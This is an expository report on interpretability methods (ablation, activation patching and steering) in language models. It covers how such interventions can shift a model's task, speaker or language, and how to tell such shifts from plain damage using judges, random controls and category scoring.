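# Frame shifts under ablation, patching and steering: when changing a language model's internals changes the task, speaker or language it acts on

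## Language models, their internal parts and the ways to change them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Researchers study these networks partly by removing, replacing or adding to their internal activity as they run, then comparing the output with what the model ordinarily produces. The output usually gets worse, but sometimes it stays fluent and competent and fits a different context, such as another task, language, speaker or situation. A *frame* is the set of assumptions about context implicit in the model's behaviour, and a *frame shift* is a change from one frame to another.

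*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) includes an example in which ablation changed both the speaker and the language of a model's answer. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was instructed in Italian to write an email to a seller who had delivered wrong or damaged goods, asking for a refund or a replacement. The unmodified model answered in Italian but wrote as the shop, thanking the customer for contacting the support team and apologising for the inconvenience. Tezuka and Inoue then set to zero the thousand neurons that most strongly push the model's later layers towards Italian, about 0.2 percent of its total. The model now wrote the requested email, as a customer whose purchase had arrived damaged, but in English. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that the same change can be graded as a failure or an improvement, depending on whether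 the grader requires Italian or checks that the email does its job.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, making each token's probability proportional to *e* raised to its logit, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If there are only two candidate tokens and one has a logit 2 higher than the other, its probability is 88 percent. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

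Between the tokens and the logits lies a stack of layers, 32 of them in Mistral-7B. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token in training, and each layer reads it and adds to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer's work as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

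x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

A final matrix converts the last vector into logits. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the last vector is a sum of contributions from all the earlier parts, and an experimenter can change one contribution at a time.

The attention step consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head weights the current and earlier positions by relevance, collects information from them in those proportions and adds the result to the current vector. Some heads have an identifiable function. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "January" into "February" in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The feed-forward step processes each position separately. Each of its neurons has a fixed vector vᵢ and an activation αᵢ that depends on the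 input, and the step's output is the sum of all the products αᵢvᵢ. Setting αᵢ to zero removes one vector from that sum, and Tezuka and Inoue did this for a thousand neurons at once.

Single neurons make poor units of meaning because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, also given by Zhang and colleagues, is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding them as nearly perpendicular directions in its activity, with many neurons taking part in each. A feature is a direction that tends to be active for one recognisable kind of content. To find features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the trained model. It rewrites each activity vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, and each entry is a candidate feature. Gould and colleagues used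 this method to find a feature that was active for "2", "32", "172", "February", "second" and "twelve", all items whose position in their sequence ends in the digit 2.

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but it can still pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt lists "pane → bread" and "mare → sea" and ends with "libro →", a capable model continues with "book", although no instruction mentions translation. Models can also learn pairings that contradict ordinary usage. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped around, so the models could learn which label went with which kind of sentence only from the examples in the prompt. What a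 model works out from such examples exists only in its internal activity during that run, where an intervention can change it.

### Ablation, patching and steering

A toy model with invented numbers makes the definitions exact. Its residual stream holds two numbers, one for language (positive for Italian, negative for English) and one for formality. The next word will be either "Gentile" or "Dear", which usually open a polite letter in Italian and English respectively, and the language number is the logit of "Gentile" minus the logit of "Dear". On an Italian request, the last attention head adds (4, 1) and the rest of the model adds (−2, 2). The final vector h is then (2, 3), and "Gentile" has a probability of 88 percent. On the same request in English, the head adds (−2, 1) and the rest of the model still adds (−2, 2), so h is (−4, 3) and "Gentile" has a probability of 2 percent.

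| Intervention on the Italian run | What the experimenter puts in | h afterwards | Probability of "Gentile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | (2, 3) | 88% |
| Zero ablation of the head | (0, 0) | (−2, 2) | 12% |
| Mean ablation, reference texts half Italian and half English | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) | 27% |
| Resample ablation, same texts | (4, 1) or (−2, 1) | (2, 3) or (−4, 3) | 88% or 2%, on average 45% |
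| Projection of the language direction | language number 0 | (0, 3) | 50% |
| Patching the head from the English run | (−2, 1) | (−4, 3) | 2% |
| Steering towards English at strength 0.5 | (−3, 0) on top of h | (−1, 3) | 27% |

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. The toy model then switches to English, because the rest of the model favors English, and loses a point of formality. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of reference texts. This preserves formality, since the head adds 1 to it on every text in the set. If the set contained only Italian texts, the average would be (4, 1) and the ablation would change nothing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) give the general rule in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, which is that replacing an output with values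 from other texts deletes the information that varies across those texts and keeps what is constant.

Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on one other text from the set, and researchers usually repeat this over many draws. Its average effect can differ from that of mean ablation even when the reference texts are identical, as the 45 and 27 percent in the table show. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that they differ because mean ablation averages the outputs before inserting them, whereas resample ablation inserts each output separately and then averages the effects.

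An ablation always replaces what it removes, because the later parts of the model need some value to work with. Zero is one such replacement, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value for the model, because there is no reason to expect a component set to zero to be in a neutral state. Some researchers choose the replacement by its results. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) looks for the constant that harms the model's predictions least. The choice makes a large difference in practice. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama overwrote a random half of the neurons in Mistral-7B's attention heads and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. The unmodified model was correct 60 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 50 percent when the original values were replaced with averages,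 48 percent with zeros, and between 18 and 27 percent with values from random or machine-generated text. Some of that spread reflects damage from combinations of values that ordinary text would never produce, which zero ablation can also create.

Experimenters can also remove a direction instead of a component. Take a direction v̂ of length 1. Projection subtracts from h the part that lies along it:

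h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

In the toy model the language direction is (1, 0), the product h · v̂ is 2, and h′ is (0, 3). The English run also ends up at (0, 3), so after projection nothing in h distinguishes the two languages. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of how models represent facts, applies the formula at every layer and every token position. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does so at all 80 layers of a large model, because later layers can write the same content back after it is removed at one layer. Projection also sets a value, because later layers receive exactly zero along the direction. In the toy model, neither the Italian nor the English request would produce that value.

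Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In the procedure described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter picks two similar prompts, runs the model on one (the source) and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the other (the destination) while overwriting selected activations with the saved ones, and checks how the output changes. The computation is the same as a single draw in resample ablation, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably. The useful difference is in how the experimenter chooses the source. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the activations for "The Colosseum is in" carry at least three pieces of information: the sentence is in English, it is about the Colosseum, and it states a location. A source prompt about the Louvre changes only the landmark,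 while "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language.

The direction of copying also matters. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, overwriting activity in a run that shows a behaviour tests whether that activity is necessary, and copying it into a run without the behaviour tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to make a model answer in Italian. Overwriting one of them during an Italian run has no effect, because the other still produces the Italian, and an experimenter might conclude that the head is irrelevant. But copying that same head's activity from the Italian run into an English run makes the model answer in Italian. If the model instead needs both heads, overwriting either one stops it from answering in Italian, and copying just one into an English run has no effect on the language.

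Steering adds a direction to the residual stream and overwrites nothing:

h′ = h + m · v

The number m sets the strength. A common way to compute v, used by Bigelow and colleagues, is to subtract the mean activity over texts that lack some property from the mean over texts that have it. For English against Italian, the toy model gives v = (−4, 3) − (2, 3) = (−6, 0). At strength 0.5, the language number falls from 2 to −1 and "Dear" becomes the more likely word. At strength 1, the Italian run matches the English one exactly, and at strength 3 the language number is −16, far beyond anything either request produces. However, v includes every average difference between the two sets of texts, so if the English examples had been more casual, steering towards English would have lowered formality too. Strengths from different studies also can't always be compared directly. *Do Language Models Feel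 the Sentiment?* (2026), for example, rescales every direction to length 1 before applying it, and under that convention the toy model would need a strength of 6 to match a strength of 1 here.

### Frames, and what a drop in accuracy leaves out

The toy model has to get only one fact about its context right, but a real prompt determines many, and four kinds matter most for the experiments on frame shifts. The task is what the text calls for, such as translating a word or naming its opposite. The language is the one the answer should be in. The speaker is the person or character whose words the model produces, such as a careful assistant, a villain in a story or a shop's support desk. The situation is the setting of the exchange, above all whether it is a test or real use. One intervention can change several of these at once. Tezuka and Inoue chose their neurons for language alone, but in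 the Italian example the speaker also changed, from the shop to the customer.

Researchers often describe frames in mental terms, such as by saying that a model "thinks" it is being tested. This means that an internal state guides the model's behaviour as a belief would, without implying that the model experiences anything. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that using words like "knows" and "thinks" makes it tempting to see these systems as more human than they are. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the mental vocabulary but requires less of the systems it describes. His "generalized propositional attitudes" would cover even a thermostat, which represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal, so having them leaves open whether a system has a mind. Chalmers also distinguishes currently active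 attitudes, which in a neural network would be in the activations, from standing ones, which would be in the weights. Ablation, patching and steering act on activations, so frames, as this report uses the term, belong with the active attitudes.

The shorthand's usefulness is partly an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening patients for chronic kidney disease. They inferred a single degree of belief about each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models. This is good evidence that "belief" helps predict a model's answers, at least for yes-or-no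 questions of fact. But the evidence comes only from outputs, so it does not show which internal state guides the answers. Intervention experiments can address that if they record what the changed model does.

Many studies record only how much the model got wrong. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) defines an "ablation score" as the difference in loss, a measure of prediction error, before and after the intervention. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) projects a sentiment direction out of three models and compares the drop in their accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative with the drop from removing random directions of the same size. The comparison is sound and shows that sentiment classification depends on that direction in particular. But the lower score doesn't show whether the model had begun to guess,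 swapped the two labels or started sorting the sentences by topic, and each of these would need a different explanation. In the Italian example, the model would score zero after the ablation on a test that accepted only correct Italian emails, and an experimenter who saw only that score might conclude that the thousand neurons hold the model's ability to write a complaint. The English email shows that the model still had this ability, and that in this run the neurons had more to do with the choice of language.

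## Telling a frame shift from damage

An intervention causes a frame shift if three conditions hold. First, the outputs fail by the standard of the original frame, which is the one the unmodified model acts on given the same input. Second, the outputs are coherent and competent by the standard of another frame that an observer can name. Third, a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to randomly chosen parts of the model of equal number or size, doesn't produce the same pattern. The original frame may differ from the one the prompt calls for, as in the Italian example, where the unmodified model wrote as the shop.

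Most interventions cause degradation or loss of frame instead of a frame shift. Degradation is worse performance within an unchanged frame, and loss of frame means outputs that fit no identifiable frame, such as gibberish or endless repetition. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, produced both in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads. Setting five particular heads to zero lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems by 41 percentage points and its average on four general tests by 1 point. The model mostly went on doing mathematics but got it wrong, which is degradation. Zeroing five random heads lowered its mathematics accuracy by only 6 points. Zeroing one particular head in the second layer caused loss of frame. The model often repeated a single sentence of its working on the mathematics problems,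 and it printed strings of backticks on a set of programming problems.

A change of style leaves the answer acceptable by the original standard, as when a steered model names the right capital in a chattier sentence. A change of content makes the answer wrong but keeps the task. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed content and task separately in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. They found groups of sparse-autoencoder features for particular countries and for particular kinds of fact, then set one group to zero while amplifying another. On a question about China's capital, swapping China for Nigeria produced "Abuja", and swapping capitals for languages produced "Chinese". Swaps of country succeeded 96 percent of the time and swaps of fact 93 percent. Both kinds of swap produce wrong answers to the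 original question, but only the swap of fact changes the task, from naming a capital to naming a language.

### Hard cases

If a model that should give antonyms instead gives synonyms for a long list of words, such as "warm" for "hot", it has shifted to another task. A few synonyms are much weaker evidence, because a damaged model that outputs loosely related words will produce some by accident. A single example can be very misleading. When Deng and colleagues asked for the antonym of "break" while steering towards a synonym of "like", the model's top answer was "love", but steering towards synonyms or antonyms in this way succeeded at most 2 percent of the time. Most failures on these verb tasks were unintelligible or unrelated to the prompt. The grading is also loose, since neither relation has a single right answer. The accepted antonyms for "possess" include "want", "need" and "fail".

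When a model answers correctly but in the wrong language, as in the English email, the language has shifted but the task hasn't, so a scorer has to record task and language separately.

A damaged model may still produce a coherent refusal, because a sentence of apology takes little competence. A refusal is evidence of a new frame, such as a cautious assistant facing a dangerous request, only if the model refuses what such an assistant would refuse and answers the rest. A model that refuses to add two numbers as readily as it refuses to describe a poison is more likely repeating a stock phrase.

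With the second-layer head set to zero, the model that Bair and colleagues studied answered every problem in another programming set with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime. That function would be a sensible answer to some question, but the model gave it regardless of the question. Competence in a frame means that outputs vary with inputs as the frame requires, so an experimenter needs to test many inputs to establish it.

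Copying is the hardest case to classify. When Deng and colleagues removed the features for Spanish from a request to translate "love", the most likely next token changed from "Amor" to "Love". The model may have switched to a task of repeating the word, or it may have lost the target language and had only the word left to output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) reports copying in arithmetic too. After selected attention heads were zeroed in a model with half a billion parameters, it completed "28.0 - 15.0 =" with "28.0". On a word problem, it gave the answer to the example in the prompt. Copying takes little skill and occurs after quite different kinds of damage, so it is safer to count it separately than to call it a frame shift.

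### What a single score hides

If every output outside the original frame counts as wrong, accuracy is a product:

accuracy = share of outputs in the frame × accuracy within the frame

The product alone isn't enough to tell damage from a frame shift. In an invented example, an unmodified model answers all 100 questions in the original frame and gets 90 right. Two interventions each halve its accuracy.

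| Outputs out of 100 | Unmodified | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original frame, correct | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| In the original frame, wrong | 10 | 55 | 5 |
| Competent in another frame | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Incoherent | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Share in frame × accuracy within it | 1.00 × 0.90 | 1.00 × 0.45 | 0.50 × 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 45% | 45% |

Intervention A only degrades the model's performance. Under intervention B, the model is as accurate as before on the 50 questions where it stays in the frame, but 40 outputs move to another frame and 10 are broken. The 90 percent accuracy within the frame still needs checking, because those 50 questions may have been the easy ones. If the unmodified model had answered all 50 correctly, B would have done some damage there too. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, the task recognition ratio in *Localizing Task Recognition and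 Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) measures the share of outputs that stay in the frame by counting any of the task's labels, right or wrong.

A rise in accuracy is just as ambiguous. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), ablating a few attention heads raised the arithmetic accuracy of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 70.4 to 83.5 percent. The ablated model may calculate better, or it may give answers in the expected form more often.

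Measures based on probabilities have the same weakness. Cross-entropy loss is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. KL divergence sums *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all tokens, where *p* is a token's probability before the intervention and *q* is its probability after. Suppose the Italian letter from the toy model can open with "Gentile", "Dear" or a stray bracket.

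| | "Gentile" | "Dear" | Stray bracket | Loss on "Gentile" | KL divergence from unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.11 | 0 |
| After damage | 5% | 5% | 90% | 3.00 | 2.46 |
| After a shift to English | 5% | 90% | 5% | 3.00 | 2.46 |

The loss depends only on how much probability "Gentile" has lost, and KL divergence is the same whether that probability went to a sensible word or to a bracket. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss, has the same problem.

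Deng and colleagues used KL divergence to find the feature groups with the largest effects on translating "love". The top three for each language included groups for the word and groups for the language, and only the tokens the model predicted distinguished the two kinds. Without the features for "love", the model's top guesses for the Spanish translation included "El", "La" and "Malo", which are still Spanish. It favoured the English "Love" when the features for Spanish were removed instead.

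### A scoring procedure

To separate these outcomes, experimenters have to classify the outputs using a list of possible frames, with a standard for each, written before any model runs. Otherwise they can match almost any odd output with some task it would have suited. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of vectors that make a model carry out a task, is a precedent for committing to predictions early. It compares its results on a set of word tasks with score ranges fixed before any run. Capitalising a word was meant as a negative control, with a predicted score of at most 0.05, but it scored 0.47, a miss that readers can see only because the prediction came first.

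Each output then goes into one category: the original frame, one of the named alternatives, "other" for coherent text that fits none of them, or "incoherent". Without "other", judges would have to put strange but coherent text in a named frame or label it incoherent. Copying and refusals need their own labels where they are common. Text cut off mid-sentence by a length limit should not be labeled incoherent. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) instructs the judge to ignore such endings when assessing fluency.

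The judge is usually another language model. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, found that a single overall rating didn't work because the judge tended to overlook a missing concept if the response followed the instruction. It therefore scores concept, instruction and fluency separately. Without a fluency score, a steered model can do well with fragments of relevant words that make no sense.

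A judge's knowledge of what a text was meant to be can also affect the rating. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), human raters worked through three screens and couldn't go back. They rated fluency from the response alone, then saw the instruction, and then the concept. A rater who has seen neither the instruction nor the concept can't mark a text as broken for being off topic. For frame shifts, judges should also not know which intervention, if any, produced the text.

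Combining the scores can hide the difference between a frame shift and damage. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* uses a harmonic mean, which is zero if any one score is zero. That suits a test of whether steering achieved its aim, but gibberish and a fluent answer to a different question can both get zero.

Judges need checking against people. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) recounts such a check on AxBench's judge, in which five people each rated 30 steered outputs. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57), but this agreement was only moderate, and it concerned ratings of quality. A study of frame shifts would need to check separately that people and the judge put outputs in the same categories, which may be impossible for some frames. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* left concepts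 such as punctuation marks out of its human study because text successfully steered towards them looks the same as broken text.

Judges then score the quality of each output by the standard of its own frame. A natural comparison is what the unmodified model writes when a prompt explicitly asks for that frame. In steering experiments, researchers have to repeat the whole procedure at several steering strengths.

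The random control needs as much thought as the judging. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) drew as many random heads as it had selected, all from outside the selected sets, and repeated the draw five times. But ablating the same number of heads doesn't guarantee the same disturbance, since some heads affect almost everything a model does. Dura and colleagues gave their small model 32 word problems, each after a worked example. The model solved 21 unmodified, none with the selected heads set to zero, and 12 with the same number of random heads set to zero. It solved only 4 when they ablated heads picked for responding strongly to injected random noise. Ablating heads that are merely sensitive can therefore cause much of the damage, and a remaining difference of 4 on 32 problems is weak evidence that the selected heads are special.

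### Stories that turn into explanations

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, made several of these checks while studying how models produce stories. They used short passages from 18 genres, from fairy tales to legal contracts, which had ratings from 1 to 5 for agency (how far the text follows a character), event sequence and world-building. They selected the sparse-autoencoder features whose activity rose most clearly with the average rating, 2,529 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,211 in Llama-3.1-8B, under 1 percent of the total in each. They then subtracted these features from the residual stream while the models answered 900 prompts, half asking for a story and half for an explanation of the same topics.

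Some of the results look like frame shifts. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the unmodified Llama wrote about swerving away from a car, hitting a pothole and falling off. With the features most closely tied to agency removed, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and that the first step is to identify the problem. The average scores also fit a shift from story to explanation. The unmodified model's stories scored 4.05 for agency and its explanations 1.78. Removing the agency features lowered the stories' score by 2.38, to about 1.67. Two language models gave these ratings from the text alone, and on 394 passages that people had also rated, their scores correlated with the human averages at 0.83 or more.

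Broken text also lacks characters and events, so damage could lower the ratings too. Liu and colleagues therefore counted an output as degenerate if it had at most two words, or if at least 60 percent of its four-word sequences were repeats. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of random features in ten separate draws.

| Share of degenerate outputs | No ablation | Random features (median of ten draws) | Story features |
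|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.1% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 7.0% | 14.1% |

Removing the story features clearly made more of the text degenerate. To test whether this explained the lower ratings, Liu and colleagues dropped every prompt on which the unmodified or the ablated output was degenerate. That left 770 of the 900 prompts for Gemma and 713 for Llama. No effect changed by more than 0.11 points, and every effect remained larger than in any of the ten random draws. Thresholds between 40 and 80 percent led to the same conclusion. When they kept only the prompts with no degenerate output in any condition, including the random draws, 409 remained for Gemma and 496 for Llama. On Gemma, agency fell by 2.02 points without the story features and by 0.37 without random ones. On Llama, it fell by 1.50 and 0.08.

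Gross damage therefore does not explain the lower ratings. Nobody scored the outputs as explanations, though, so their quality as explanations is unknown, and some that would pass the filter are clearly poor. One of Llama's ablated stories began "River is a place where people gather" and opened its next three sentences with the same six words. It would still pass, because only a third of the four-word sequences in its first thirty words are repeats.

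The random control is also weaker than it seems. It removes the same number of features, but sparse-autoencoder features are inactive on most text, so removing a random thousand of them may change very little. In Llama, removing random features lowered agency by only 0.06 points and produced no more broken text than usual. A harder test would change the residual stream by an equal amount in unrelated directions. The study gives strong evidence that these features support storytelling, but its evidence for a shift from telling stories to explaining consists mainly of examples.

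### Frames as the observer's categories

A sceptic can object that frames are the experimenter's categories and not the model's. An experimenter who starts with the labels "story" and "explanation" will sort outputs into those two, but the model's internals may be organised around something else, such as sentence length or the presence of names. The features that Liu and colleagues found give this objection some support, because automatic descriptions of several features with strong links to storytelling mention only punctuation and the ends of sentences.

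The best reply is that a frame is justified if it predicts behaviour that wasn't used to define it. The "story" frame does fairly well on this test. Removing the story features lowered Gemma's accuracy at picking the right ending for a short English story by 9 points more than removing random features did, and Llama's by 6. Neither model had a comparable loss on elementary science questions. Liu and colleagues had selected the features using only English passages, yet Gemma also got worse at picking story endings in Russian, Chinese and Hindi. Llama showed no clear loss outside English, so the prediction only partly held.

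The same test can count against a category. Removing the features assigned to world-building, which some theorists of narrative treat as a dimension of its own, lowered the ratings for agency and events at least as much as the rating for world-building. These features therefore don't give separate control over world-building, though a reader may still find the distinction natural.

Deng and colleagues tested their own categories in a similar way. They extracted the feature groups from prompts that listed examples in full sentences, then tested them on direct questions. The 93 percent success rate for swapping one kind of country fact for another comes from these direct questions, so "asking for the capital" and "asking for the language" predicted behaviour beyond the prompts used to define them. "Asking for a synonym" and "asking for an antonym" did not, although English speakers can tell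 them apart. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model handles such relations mainly in its attention heads, which their method didn't search.

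## Recognising a task and carrying it out

A model that learns from examples in its prompt has to work out which kind of answer the prompt calls for (task recognition) and which answer goes with which input (task learning). Suppose the prompt contains "I hate this movie. Sentiment: negative" and "This movie is great. Sentiment: positive", and ends with "I like this movie. Sentiment:". A model that managed only task recognition would always answer "positive" or "negative", but would be right only about half the time.

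Pan and colleagues distinguished task recognition from task learning in 2023 by altering the labels in prompts and measuring how much accuracy remained. The distinction matters for frame shifts because disrupting task learning leaves the model in its frame but performing badly, while disrupting task recognition takes it out of the frame. Yang, Cho and Inoue set out to disrupt each separately in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*.

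### Recognition heads and learning heads

The final matrix of a language model holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the last vector in the residual stream. Since the residual stream is a sum, a head with output *a* adds *a* · *w* to the logit of a token with vector *w*, apart from some rescaling. Yang and colleagues took each head's output at the last position of the prompt and kept only the part that lies in the space spanned by the label tokens' vectors, which for two labels is a plane. If *Pa* is the part they kept, the two scores are:

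recognition score = length of *Pa*

learning score = average of *a* · (*w*_correct − *w*_wrong) over the wrong labels, divided by the length of *Pa*

In an example with invented numbers, "positive" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "negative" has the vector (0, 1, 0), and "positive" is correct.

| Head | Output | Recognition score | Learning score | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3, 0) | 4.24 | 0 | raises both equally |
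| B | (1, −1, 4) | 1.41 | 1.41 | raises "positive", lowers "negative" |
| C | (−3, −3, 0) | 4.24 | 0 | lowers both equally |

Head A raises the correct label's logit more than head B does, but doesn't help the model choose between the labels. An older method, which picks learning heads by how much they raise that logit, would therefore pick A over B. When Yang and colleagues tried this method, it mostly picked recognition heads, and removing them did not leave the model guessing among the labels. Their own recognition score is also flawed, because it measures length, which has no sign. Head C therefore scores as high as head A, although it pushes the model away from both labels. Since the scores can only suggest which heads matter, ablation is needed to show what those heads do.

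Yang and colleagues used seven classification datasets. Two classify film reviews by sentiment, one separates subjective from objective sentences, one sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, and three ask whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt had eight examples. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues summed each head's scores over 50 prompts and removed the top 3 percent of each kind of head, about 30 of the 1,024 heads in their main model, Llama-3-8B. They reported both accuracy and the task recognition ratio, which is the share of predictions inside the label set.

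Removing the recognition heads cut the ratio from nearly 100 percent to about 20. Accuracy can't exceed the ratio, so it fell well below the 40 percent expected from guessing among the labels at random on these datasets. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 points but the ratio by only about 10, so at least 20 of the 30 points came from choosing the wrong label. The pattern was similar in five other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

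Yang and colleagues ran two further tests in which they changed the examples before the ablation. In the first, they shuffled the characters of the example texts and kept the labels, so the prompt still showed which labels were in use but not what kind of text each went with. Removing the learning heads then had little effect, as one would expect if there was nothing left to learn, while removing the recognition heads was as harmful as before. In the second, they kept the texts and replaced the labels with digits, such as 0 for "negative" and 1 for "positive". Removing the learning heads had its usual effect, but removing the recognition heads now had little effect.

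Yang and colleagues take the digit result to mean that the recognition heads had handled the original label set, which no longer applied. But in the Llama models, removing recognition heads selected using a film-review dataset also drove accuracy and the ratio close to zero on a dataset labelled "true" and "false", so the heads are not tied to particular labels. They may handle labels that are ordinary words, while other heads handle digits.

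The order of the layers is also odd. In Llama-3-8B the recognition heads sit at layer 26 of 32 on average and the learning heads at layer 17, so the model seems to choose between the labels before it recognises the task. Yang and colleagues explain that both terms refer to logits. The gap between the right and wrong labels opens after a few layers, but the labels overtake all other words only much later. "Recognition" here means favouring the label words over the rest of the vocabulary, which a model could do late, after identifying the task by some other means.

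### What replaces a lost task

An answer outside the label set shows that the model has left its frame, but not that it has adopted another. With the recognition heads removed, about 80 percent of answers fell outside the set, and Yang and colleagues did not sort them. If these answers were words like "good" and "bad", the model was still judging sentiment. If they were the opening words of another review, it had switched to continuing the text, and if they were stray punctuation, it had no frame at all. The share of answers inside the set would be about 20 percent in each case. This measure can also overstate how well the model recognises the task, since a model that simply repeats the last label in the prompt scores 100 percent.

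In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a Llama model with 3 billion parameters keeps its ability to do a task when it fails to recognise the task from examples. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and fitted the gates so that the model failed at five word tasks when given ten examples but still succeeded when given a written instruction and one example. They then tested it on a sixth task left out of the fitting, and repeated this until each of the six tasks had been left out once. Accuracy with ten examples fell to zero on the left-out task every time. With an instruction, accuracy held up well for naming capitals, translating into French and forming past tenses, but fell from 98 to 21 percent for forming plurals. When they fitted the gates to make the model fail with an instruction and succeed with examples, its accuracy on plurals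 fell from 98 to 0 percent with an instruction but only to 92 percent with examples.

For several tasks, then, the model can still perform the task when one way of eliciting it no longer works. However, the ten-example prompts for all six tasks shared a layout, so the gates may have disabled the model's response to that layout rather than its ability to infer a task. Again, a score of zero doesn't show what the model did instead.

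In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Google's Gemma-2 9B sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by a new sum. After 16 examples, the model continued the pattern correctly 86 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues traced the extra one to six attention heads and replaced their outputs with those the same heads produced on a prompt with ordinary sums. The model then gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same to six random heads changed little.

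This meets all three conditions for a frame shift. Ordinary addition is the *fallback frame* here, the frame a model uses when the one that fits the text is suppressed. After the same ablation, the model also gave the ordinary base-10 answer to all 300 test sums in base 8. But the unmodified model had already usually given the base-10 answer where it differed from the base-8 one.

The replacement outputs came from a run on ordinary addition, so the ablation might have worked by introducing that task. A further test by Ye and colleagues makes this less likely. They added the outputs of the six heads, and of three weaker ones, to prompts such as "2=2" followed by "3=", which call for repeating the number. Together, these outputs made the model favour the next number up. The heads therefore supply the extra one, and the ablation worked mainly by removing it.

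This behaviour counts as a frame shift, but it doesn't show that the model represents "ordinary addition" as its task. In Ye and colleagues' account, early layers compute the ordinary sum and later heads adjust it, so a model that only skips the adjustment gives the same answers as one that has switched to ordinary addition.

### Putting a task in

If attention heads carry a task from the examples to the answer, an experimenter should be able to insert the task into a prompt without examples. Two teams did this in 2023. Todd and colleagues called the inserted activity a function vector, and Hendel, Geva and Globerson called theirs a task vector. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) describe and compare the two in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*.

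To build a function vector for antonyms, the experimenter first finds the heads that contribute to the task. The usual method is to shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows a consistent task, and then overwrite one head's output with its average over intact antonym prompts. If this clearly raises the probability of the right answer, the head counts as a function-vector head. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs. The experimenter adds it to the residual stream at the last token of a bare prompt such as "fast →", and if it works, the model answers "slow". A task vector is the whole residual stream at the final arrow of a prompt with examples, so it requires no search for heads. The experimenter uses it to overwrite the residual stream at the arrow of the bare prompt.

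Yang and colleagues built function vectors from each of their two kinds of head, recognition heads and learning heads. On the classification datasets, vectors from recognition heads raised accuracy without examples to about the level the model reached with examples, and vectors from learning heads helped less. Two Qwen models, which already did better without examples, gained equally from both kinds of vector. When the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, vectors from learning heads did best. A language model rated the reviews out of 10 for coherence and for matching the requested sentiment. Steering lowered the ratings in one model, Yi-34B.

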